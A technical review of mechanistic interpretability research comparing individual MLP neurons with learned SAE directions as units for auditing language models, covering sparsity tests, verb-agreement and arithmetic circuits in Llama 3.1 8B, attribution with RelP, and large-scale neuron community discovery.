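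However, a group of neurons can store more facts than it has neurons if the facts share a structure. Suppose ten neurons each represent a country and promote every word connected with it, while five others represent relations such as "capital" and "currency". When "France" and "capital" are both active, both neurons promote Paris, but only the "capital" neuron promotes Rome. Fifteen readable neurons can then store 50 facts. The scheme fails for arbitrary facts such as people's birthdays, which no combination of general concepts predicts, so Heimersheim's argument still applies to them.

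In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed more, but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that having it in both places would cause too much interference. VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into components, also produced fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Shone and Dunlap's result fits this view fairly well, because if unrelated facts shared neurons arbitrarily, many of the neurons behind a fact should have nothing to do with it.

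### The sparsity test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (without separate experts) and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

The share fell with size in all four dense families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

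| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, but the share of them it needs falls by less than half. The increases in the table do not rank the families, because the families cover different ranges of model size.

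The replication also changes the headline figure for the model in the original experiment. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not include it in the 7.8% of neurons that they kept. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. The arithmetic works if the shared expert has 512 neurons per layer:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

Leaving the shared expert intact uses more neurons than necessary, though. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit. That is still sparse, but about 1.5 times the published share.

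The replication's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, is stronger than these results support. The researchers counted how many neurons a model needs but didn't measure how many of them a person can understand. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token, and each of them could still have a clear description. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

### The text behind a description

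The text used to write and test a neuron's description limits how good that description can be. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers should test neurons on the unfamiliar inputs for which people want interpretability. The proposed inputs include patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, strange tokens known to disrupt models, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. An auditor should also learn more about the model's behaviour from a useful explanation than from reading the prompt.

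This objection applies especially to detection against random text, because a description based on a neuron's common uses can score well even if it omits a rare one. Text written to activate a neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus does go beyond the data, but a model writes it from the existing description. If the description is "Titanic", the new text will probably be about the Titanic and won't reveal an unrelated trigger. Heimersheim similarly worries that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation.

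The objection applies to directions too, because an SAE also learns its directions from a dataset. The SAEs that Sharkey and colleagues discuss had no good direction for refusal until their training text included chats. Neurons have an advantage here because they exist before anyone chooses a dataset. The auditor can return to the same neuron with new text and revise its description, whereas an SAE that lacks the right direction may need more training.

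### Thousands of readable neurons at once

Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take nearly 800 hours at ten seconds each. AI agents could read faster, but they would still have to work out how the neurons act together. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. This rough estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what nearly every neuron does and still not know how the model reaches an answer.

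Looking at the connections between neurons does not solve the problem by itself. The product kⱼ · vᵢ measures how strongly one neuron's output feeds into another's input. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic, but they point out that a large connection can be misleading even between interpretable parts. If the two parts are never active on the same text, the model never uses the connection. They use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

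Small connections can mislead an auditor in the opposite way. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the read and write vectors all have length 1 and point in random directions. The product for a typical pair is about 1/64 in size, which looks negligible. But if 10,000 neurons are active with strength 1, their combined effect on a later neuron is typically about 100/64, or 1.6. A single neuron active at the same strength would have an effect of 1 even if its write vector matched the later neuron's read vector perfectly. Trained vectors aren't random, and training may reduce this interference, but an auditor can't assume that thousands of small effects cancel out.

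A group is therefore useful to an auditor only if it is small enough to study as a whole and accounts for most of the behaviour in question. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far too many neurons to study together, but preserving a single behaviour may not. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough for one narrow task.

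## Verb agreement and addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" above "is". Other researchers found a small group of neurons that adds numbers in the same model. The first study uses learned directions as a benchmark that neurons have to match, while the second uses them to find the neurons.

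### Choosing neurons for a verb

The sentences come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which traced verb agreement through SAE directions. They follow four templates. Some put a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Each sentence is paired with another in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to choose a circuit (a set of units that accounts for the behaviour) and 40 more to test it.

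Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over sentences. Faithfulness and completeness both measure how much of m remains after ablation, on a scale where 0 is its value with everything ablated and 1 is its value in the full model. Faithfulness is measured with everything outside the circuit ablated. Completeness is measured with only the circuit ablated, so it should be close to 0. An auditor needs both numbers because a model may have two separate ways of getting the verb right. A circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but ablating it leaves the other in place, so completeness is also close to 1. Because m is a difference, a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally affects neither number, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between two verb forms but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

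There are too many possible sets of neurons to test them all, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect on m and kept the neurons with the largest estimates. They began with integrated gradients, a standard method. It moves a neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, and measures at each step how sensitive m is to a small change in that activation. The estimate is the average sensitivity times the total change in activation.

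With this method, measuring neurons before the layer's output projection gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring after it. The output projection multiplies each neuron's activation by its write vector and adds up the results. A write vector usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so preserving one neuron's contribution after the projection requires keeping thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs had used these output coordinates as their "neurons". Much of the evidence that neurons make poor circuits therefore came from measuring output coordinates.

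### What RelP changes

SAE directions still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did, and the remaining gap came from the estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradients become noisy in deep networks, and replaces part of the calculation. The method runs the model normally and records the number by which each normalization step divides, the attention weights, and the factor by which each nonlinear function scales its input. It then works backwards from m to the neurons, treating these recorded values as constants.

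Normalization shows why this helps. Dividing a vector with a single entry, 5, by its own size gives 1, and the result would still be 1 if the entry were 6. Because a small change in the entry has no effect, an ordinary gradient gives it no credit, even though the output depends on nothing else. With the divisor fixed at 5, the entry gets a credit of 5 × 1/5 = 1, which is the whole output.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves each credit so that they add up to 6.

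In GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated effects of MLP outputs with the effects they measured by replacing those outputs. The correlation was 0.006 for a plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. Integrated gradients are a stronger baseline than a plain gradient. On verb agreement in a much smaller model, RelP only matched them, though it required less computation.

The gain was larger in Llama 3.1 8B. With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness using about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, and neurons now did as well as SAE directions. They count a neuron once for each token position where it matters, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. RelP simplifies only the estimates, and the researchers scored the final circuits on the unmodified model. The result also held when they chose neurons without using the partner sentences,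 and neurons remained competitive with SAE directions in two Gemma 2 models.

Two hundred neurons are few enough to look up individually, and some make sense. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. Middle layers generally represent the subject's number at the noun, and late layers represent the verb's form just before the verb appears. But the automatic description of another neuron in the circuit is about production processes in the chemical industry. The connections are harder to study. Even a search that started from only 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

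### The cost of a learned dictionary

If neurons and SAE directions give circuits of similar size, the choice between them depends on other costs. The first cost of an SAE is reconstruction error. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as an approximation x̂, so

x = x̂ + e

where e is whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Researchers who build a circuit from SAE directions have to decide what to do with e. Suppose the intact model separates the two verb forms by 4 points, the dictionary entries account for 3 of them and e for the other 1, and full ablation leaves no gap. A circuit that keeps e has a faithfulness of 1, but part of it has no description. Without e, faithfulness is 0.75.

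Arora and colleagues followed the usual procedure and allowed SAE circuits to include the error term e as a single unit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* warns that this makes a comparison with neurons unfair, because e is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. Including e favoured the SAEs, which makes the neurons' equal performance more impressive. What a neuron circuit leaves out is other neurons, which an auditor can examine one by one.

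A second problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several narrower ones. An entry for plural nouns might become separate entries for plural people, vehicles and animals. A related problem is absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive on cases that a more specific entry covers. If a dictionary has its own entry for "secretaries", its entry for plural nouns may not respond to that word. An auditor who ablated the plural-noun entry would then find that the model still made the verb agree with "secretaries", and might wrongly conclude that it didn't use the noun's number.

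Retraining a dictionary from a different random start also produces partly different entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the differences are concentrated in entries that do not correspond to single neurons.

SAE directions may still be easier to interpret than neurons, since crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* rated them significantly more interpretable. However, Arora and colleagues' account of earlier work suggests that those neurons were output coordinates. If so, the ratings are weak evidence about neurons measured before the projection. Arora and colleagues showed that neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits, but they did not ask people to rate both.

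### From Dallas to Austin

A longer chain of reasoning better shows what an auditor could do with such a circuit. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to infer that the state is Texas, which neither the question nor the answer mentions. Lindsey and colleagues had already traced how another model answers this question, using cross-layer transcoders, which are learned dictionaries that stand in for the MLP layers.

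RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Texas" group has two neurons, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number α. A neuron with activation a and write vector v normally adds av to the residual stream, so this is the same as steering with the vector

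(α − 1)av

When the "Texas" group was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This is good evidence that the two neurons carry the intermediate step. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases. The model can therefore complete the first step, identifying the state (such as Texas), without completing the second, naming its capital.

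The groups simplify the circuit. The researchers left out 234 of the circuit's 257 neurons and chose a separate value of α, between −4 and 4, for each group. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. The labels describe what these neurons do in this question, and an auditor could not assume that they apply elsewhere.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, started from directions. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. Its activations at the word "August" arrange the 12 months in a circle, but the model does not use that circle for the calculation.

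The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where this happens. The method learns a small set of directions, which span a subspace, by swapping activations in that subspace between prompts. For example, if a subspace holds only the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts the directions until such swaps give the expected answer as often as possible.

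The best subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The MLP in layer 18 does much of the adding. Just before it, swapping the starting point or the number to add worked more than 93% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked well.

Swaps between tasks show that the model does the same kind of adding in each. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tends to produce February, and copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produces 14, or sometimes 114. The model gets many harder questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", but when it answered a months question wrongly, the swap still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. The mistake therefore often comes later, when the model turns the sum into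 a month, which the wrong answers alone would not show.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The researchers then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the answer subspace. They scored each neuron by dividing the length of its write vector's projection onto the subspace by the vector's full length. A random vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06, for a 16-dimensional subspace. In the addition task, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4, a cut-off the researchers chose by eye. About half of the 28 also passed it for months and for weekdays, and nearly all did for hours.

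They tested the group by setting activations in layer 18 to zero:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |

The 28 neurons are sufficient only within their layer, because every other layer kept working. They also aren't strictly necessary, since the model still got half of the hours questions right without them. When only the 28 remained, most of the extra errors in addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons that matter for those sums.

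### Adding angles

Feucht and colleagues explain the 28 neurons with a code that represents numbers as angles. In a code with period 10, each number n is at 36n degrees on a circle, so numbers with the same last digit share an angle. In 7 + 5, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72, and 72 degrees is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12.

The model has circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Those with longer periods distinguish 12 from 22, and those with shorter periods help to separate neighbours such as 12 and 13. A circle needs two directions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. On the circle with period 10, 3 and 7 both have a cosine of −0.31, so no cut-off along the cosine direction alone can separate them.

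Multiplication is one way to add angles, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 7 and 5 this gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. A gated neuron multiplies two readings, so it could form such products if one reading came from each number. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one number through each of their two read vectors, but in plain addition all 28 mix the two numbers in both readings. Some of the neurons look more like entries in a table than like cosines. One with period 5 has a strong gate reading when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading is strong when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The paper shows that the neurons combine two numbers on these circles, but not that they use this formula.

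The evidence for the circles themselves is better. The 28 neurons fall into groups that activate with different periods, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. On the prompt "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points at roughly the correct angle. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in two other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning sharpened the circles in layer 18, so they survive further training in at least one case.

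To test causation, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on addition alone, then used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average the model gave the answer they steered towards. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plainer account of the same work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Ablating the two neurons with period 2 is a cleaner test because it doesn't require enlarging the circles. The ablation moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity.

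Days of the week fit least well. To make their results fit, the researchers had to count Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had described arithmetic without circles. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high faithfulness, and the important neurons differed considerably between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The researchers treat each neuron as a heuristic, a simple rule that links a pattern in the numbers to plausible answers. For example, a neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those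 results. Each rule has a small effect, and the right answer gets the highest score because many rules favour it.

The researchers drew up a list of rules by looking at activation patterns, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. So the rules predict which prompts a neuron matters for, although other neurons can often make up for its loss.

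The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A rule such as "the first number is even" describes a neuron with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues explain how neurons with the same period combine to give an angle, which a list of separate rules does not. But they explain only one layer and one operation, and they did not study how the model turns 14 into February.

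Later layers may look more like a bag of heuristics. In the chat version of the model, Arora and colleagues found neurons whose effect on the answer depends strongly on the last digit of the sum, with at least one for every digit from 0 to 9. All the neurons they list are in layer 19 or later. This would fit with layer 18 computing the sum and later neurons each promoting the answers that end in one digit. The automatic description of the second-best neuron for 7 is about years in texts on US presidents and history, so an auditor searching the descriptions for arithmetic would probably have missed this neuron.

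### One mechanism in two descriptions

For verb agreement, neurons and SAE directions are alternative ways to divide the computation into parts, and an auditor can compare them by size, accuracy and the resources they require. This comparison would make little sense for addition, because the subspace shows where the sum is and lets an investigator read or replace it, while the neurons show which parts of the network put it there. An investigator could not learn from ablating the neurons that the model computed 30 for "twenty months after October", or from the subspace alone that six neurons handle remainders after division by 5.

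The two descriptions agree partly because Feucht and colleagues chose neurons for their alignment with the subspace. The ablations provide an independent check, since the selection did not guarantee that removing 28 neurons would cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* provides another check by ranking neurons with a gradient-based estimate, without using any subspace. Between 61% and 93% of the known neurons ranked in the top 40.

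An auditor can use RelP before having any idea of the mechanism, because it needs only prompts and an output to explain. Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis about the steps of the computation and thousands of prompt pairs with known answers.

### Short prompts from templates

Both studies rely on short prompts that follow a few templates. The 40 test pairs for each type of verb agreement have the same structure as the 300 pairs that Arora and colleagues used to choose the neurons. A circuit that works on "The secretaries near the cars" may not be enough when several clauses separate the subject from the verb.

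Results varied when Feucht and colleagues tried other wordings. For questions about a deadline in a certain number of days, the model did as well with only the 28 neurons left in layer 18 as it did intact. For questions about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% in the intact model, 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them, so the group was no better than the rest of the layer for that wording. The intact model was also much less accurate on several of the new wordings, which makes the effect of an ablation harder to interpret. The researchers did not test subtraction, such as "four months before July", or any other model.

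A person also chose the task in each study, which an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour cannot do. Choosing the task was not necessary for addition, because the search for neuron communities found an eight-neuron group for it without task labels.

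## Neuron groups found by a search of ten million prompts

An auditor looking for behaviours that nobody has named has to find groups of neurons first and then work out what they do. Researchers developed this approach in stages, starting with probes, which can find a small group of neurons but only for a property that someone has labelled.

### Probes limited to k neurons

An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every neuron in a layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes with at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the probe uses the neuron that best predicts a given property of the text, and raising k shows whether a few more neurons predict it better. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 1.4 billion sets of three, too many to try, so the researchers kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without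 the property. For small k, they then used an algorithm guaranteed to find the best set among those neurons. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Three neurons in one early layer together detect the phrase "social security". Each responds to the phrase and responds little to either word without the other, but also responds to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security" and 5 on a different unrelated phrase that doesn't activate the other two. No cut-off on a single neuron would pick out "social security". The three activations sum to 9 for "social security" and 5 for each of the other phrases, so a cut-off of 7 on the sum would pick it out.

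Gurnee and colleagues believed that this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. It shows that a probe can read the sum, but not that any later neuron does. Cammarata found the same step missing in the car circuit of InceptionV1. The fact that a probe needs several neurons also does not prove superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer player", and a probe would need all three even though each has a clear meaning.

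A probe's results depend as much on the texts without the property as on those with it. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in the probe's test set, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which seldom appear in the random text used as examples without the property.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same weakness on a larger scale when they probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. Single neurons ranked text with the phrase above text without it about 99% of the time, but the phrase was almost never what activated those neurons most. In a learned dictionary, the phrase was what activated the entries most in 75.6% of cases. A sparse probe can therefore find neurons that carry information about a property without finding neurons that stand for it.

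### Groups from a table of activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did without labels. They recorded a layer's activations as a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and split it into two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z lists the neuron weights of one group, and Y contains the strength of each group at each token. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so the method builds each token's activations by adding groups. Suppose one group has the weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 1, 3, 0). At a token where their strengths are 1 and 2, the four neurons have activations of 2, 3, 6 and 0. The second neuron belongs to both groups.

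During training, the method keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each group, which leaves about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Because the resulting direction has relatively few nonzero weights, an auditor can trace it to particular neurons. An auditor can also see directly from Y which tokens gave rise to the group.

To test detection, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 groups per layer and write sentences that did and did not fit the description. More than three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better than the others, about the same as for large public SAEs. To test steering, the researchers added each group to the model's activations after the words "I think that", and a judge scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The groups beat SAE directions in every layer tested and often matched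 or beat directions computed from labelled sentences.

The experiment was small, which limits what we can conclude from this win. The researchers fitted their groups to 200 sentences about 20 chosen concepts, but drew the public SAE directions at random from much larger dictionaries. They also trained SAEs on the same 200 sentences, but training was unstable with so little data. The steering scores were also low, with an average for concept and fluency combined of 0.45 out of 2 in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that systematic comparisons at large scale are still scarce.

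The most useful finding for an auditor is that related groups can overlap. In GPT-2 Large, the groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. When the researchers amplified the core, the scores of all seven days rose by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised Monday's score by 2.0 points and lowered every other day's. The pattern has exceptions, since amplifying Saturday's own neurons also raised Sunday's score a little. Still, the overlap shows why assigning each neuron to only one group can be a mistake.

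Shabalin and Piotrowski found small combinations of neurons by starting from a learned dictionary instead. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", one of its active neurons also responds to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". The meaning these neurons have in common is "red", though none of them has that meaning individually. One dictionary entry that responds to "red" is close to a weighted sum of four neurons, including the first two. The similarity is 0.85 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron.

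Shafran, Geiger and Geva have since moved away from neuron groups. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the residual stream into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it. Moving activations towards a region's centre often steered models better than SAE directions did. The method can describe concepts that no single direction captures, but unlike the earlier one, it does not identify the neurons involved.

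### Linking neurons that matter together

Factorisation groups neurons that are active together, but a neuron can be active without affecting the model's answer. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group neurons by their estimated effect. For each prompt they give every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B a score:

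score = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. The derivative measures how much log p changes per unit of activation, so the product estimates how much log p would change if the neuron's activation went to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3 scores 0.6. Because the score is an absolute value, neurons that lower the token's probability count as much as those that raise it.

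The method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt. It skips the last two layers, where the effect is spread over more neurons. The researchers ran it on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They added about half a million prompts from narrower sources, such as code and quiz questions.

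The researchers next build a graph in which each neuron is a point and a link joins two neurons that the method often picks for the same prompts. Raw counts would mostly link neurons that the method picks frequently. If it picks each of two neurons on 1% of prompts, they will coincide by chance on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers therefore use a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. They keep a link only if the z-score is at least 8 and the count is at least 5. This pair would need about 1,250 shared prompts. Two average neurons, each picked on about one prompt in 2,900, would need only about 11.

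Leiden, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the graph into communities. The version used here scores a community by adding up the weights of its links and subtracting a fixed amount γ for every pair of members. Suppose the links among three neurons have weights of 100, 100 and 10. With γ = 32, the three together score 210 − 96 = 114 and the best pair scores 68, so the algorithm keeps all three. With γ = 64, the three score 18 and the best pair scores 36, so it drops the third neuron. No single value of γ suits every behaviour, so the researchers used six, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the resulting communities that had up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which the method picks on more than 20% of prompts.

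### The tests a community has to pass

A community found this way is only a candidate, because its neurons may simply respond to the same text. Shilov and colleagues therefore ablated neurons on new prompts by setting them to zero at the last token. They measured the effect as a KL divergence, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after ablation and is 0 if nothing changes. If the intact model is certain of a token and the altered model gives it probability q, the divergence is −ln q. A divergence of 0.7 then means that the token's probability fell from 100% to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it fell to about 82%.

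| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If a layer's neurons contribute nothing to a prediction, removing all the neurons outside a community changes nothing, so any community is "sufficient" there. The layer test guards against this. The researchers tried every subset of the layers that a community spans, and counted the community as explaining a prompt if it passed all three tests on the same subset.

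Sufficiency has a narrow meaning here, because attention, the MLP neurons in all other layers and everything at earlier token positions keep working. The other layers also kept working when Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 addition neurons.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. It consists of six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model gives "essential" a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the most likely next word is "crucial", which has a similar meaning but doesn't fit "an".

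A community that passes its tests on some prompts might still not account for most cases of the behaviour. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. When they instead kept only the six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median was 0.053. The six neurons made no difference on some prompts, mostly common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model can presumably predict the next word without them.

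Removing all the neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones caused median damage of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing the six neurons alone. So the other neurons in those layers seem to increase the damage once the six are gone, perhaps because they promote words that fit the topic regardless of the article. An auditor should not read the 4.99 as a measure of how much the six neurons contribute.

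The researchers also tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with the other neurons in the six layers switched off apart from the always-on ones:

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
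| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 does most of the work if it is the only one left, yet the model hardly misses it when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. The way a model turns scores into probabilities can produce such a pattern. Suppose that words beginning with a consonant lead by 3 points without the community, and that each of the six neurons gives vowel words 2 points. With all six, vowel words lead by 9 points and get more than 99.9% of the probability. They still get 99.9% with five neurons and 95% with three, but only 27% with one and 5% with none. (The real neurons contribute unequally.)

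An auditor who ablated these neurons one at a time would see almost no effect and might conclude that none of them mattered. The same method would work well on another community, seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that copy a name from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model repeats "Delta" when the file is mentioned again, but without the community it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Both communities passed the same tests, which evaluate a community as a whole and do not show whether every member matters.

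### Votes, backups and recall

Redundant voting resembles pattern completion in the mouse cortex in that a few members can produce the effect of the whole group. But in the mouse, stimulating a few cells made the others fire. In the experiment on "an", the removed neurons stay at zero, and the model still makes the prediction because the remaining votes are enough. Nobody has raised the activation of the neuron in layer 2 to see whether this activates the later ones.

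Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may be circuits whose neurons perform successive steps, while others may reinforce one or two directions across several layers. If the "an" community is the second kind, "six neurons" and "one direction" describe the same mechanism. An auditor could check this by comparing the neurons' write vectors, and by testing whether ablating their common direction after layer 14 does the same damage as ablating the neurons.

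Some redundancy is harder to find because the backup components do nothing until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small involving attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model choose "Mary". Removing them cuts the right name's lead of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model.

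To fix this, they ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. This ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces some of the apparent repair to components that already oppose the main ones in the intact model, rather than to backups.

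The community search scores neurons in the intact model, so it can find voters, which are already active, but is likely to miss dormant backups. A backup outside the community could also restore the right answer after the ablation. The community would then fail the necessity test, and the search would discard a group that normally produces the behaviour.

### How much the communities cover

The communities explain 10.3% of held-out prompts in at least one layer, 8.7% in at least four layers and 3.3% in at least twelve. Communities limited to 16 neurons still explain 6.7% in at least one layer, so most of this coverage doesn't depend on large groups. A community "explains" a prompt if it accounts for the contribution of the chosen layers, which may be only one layer out of 32.

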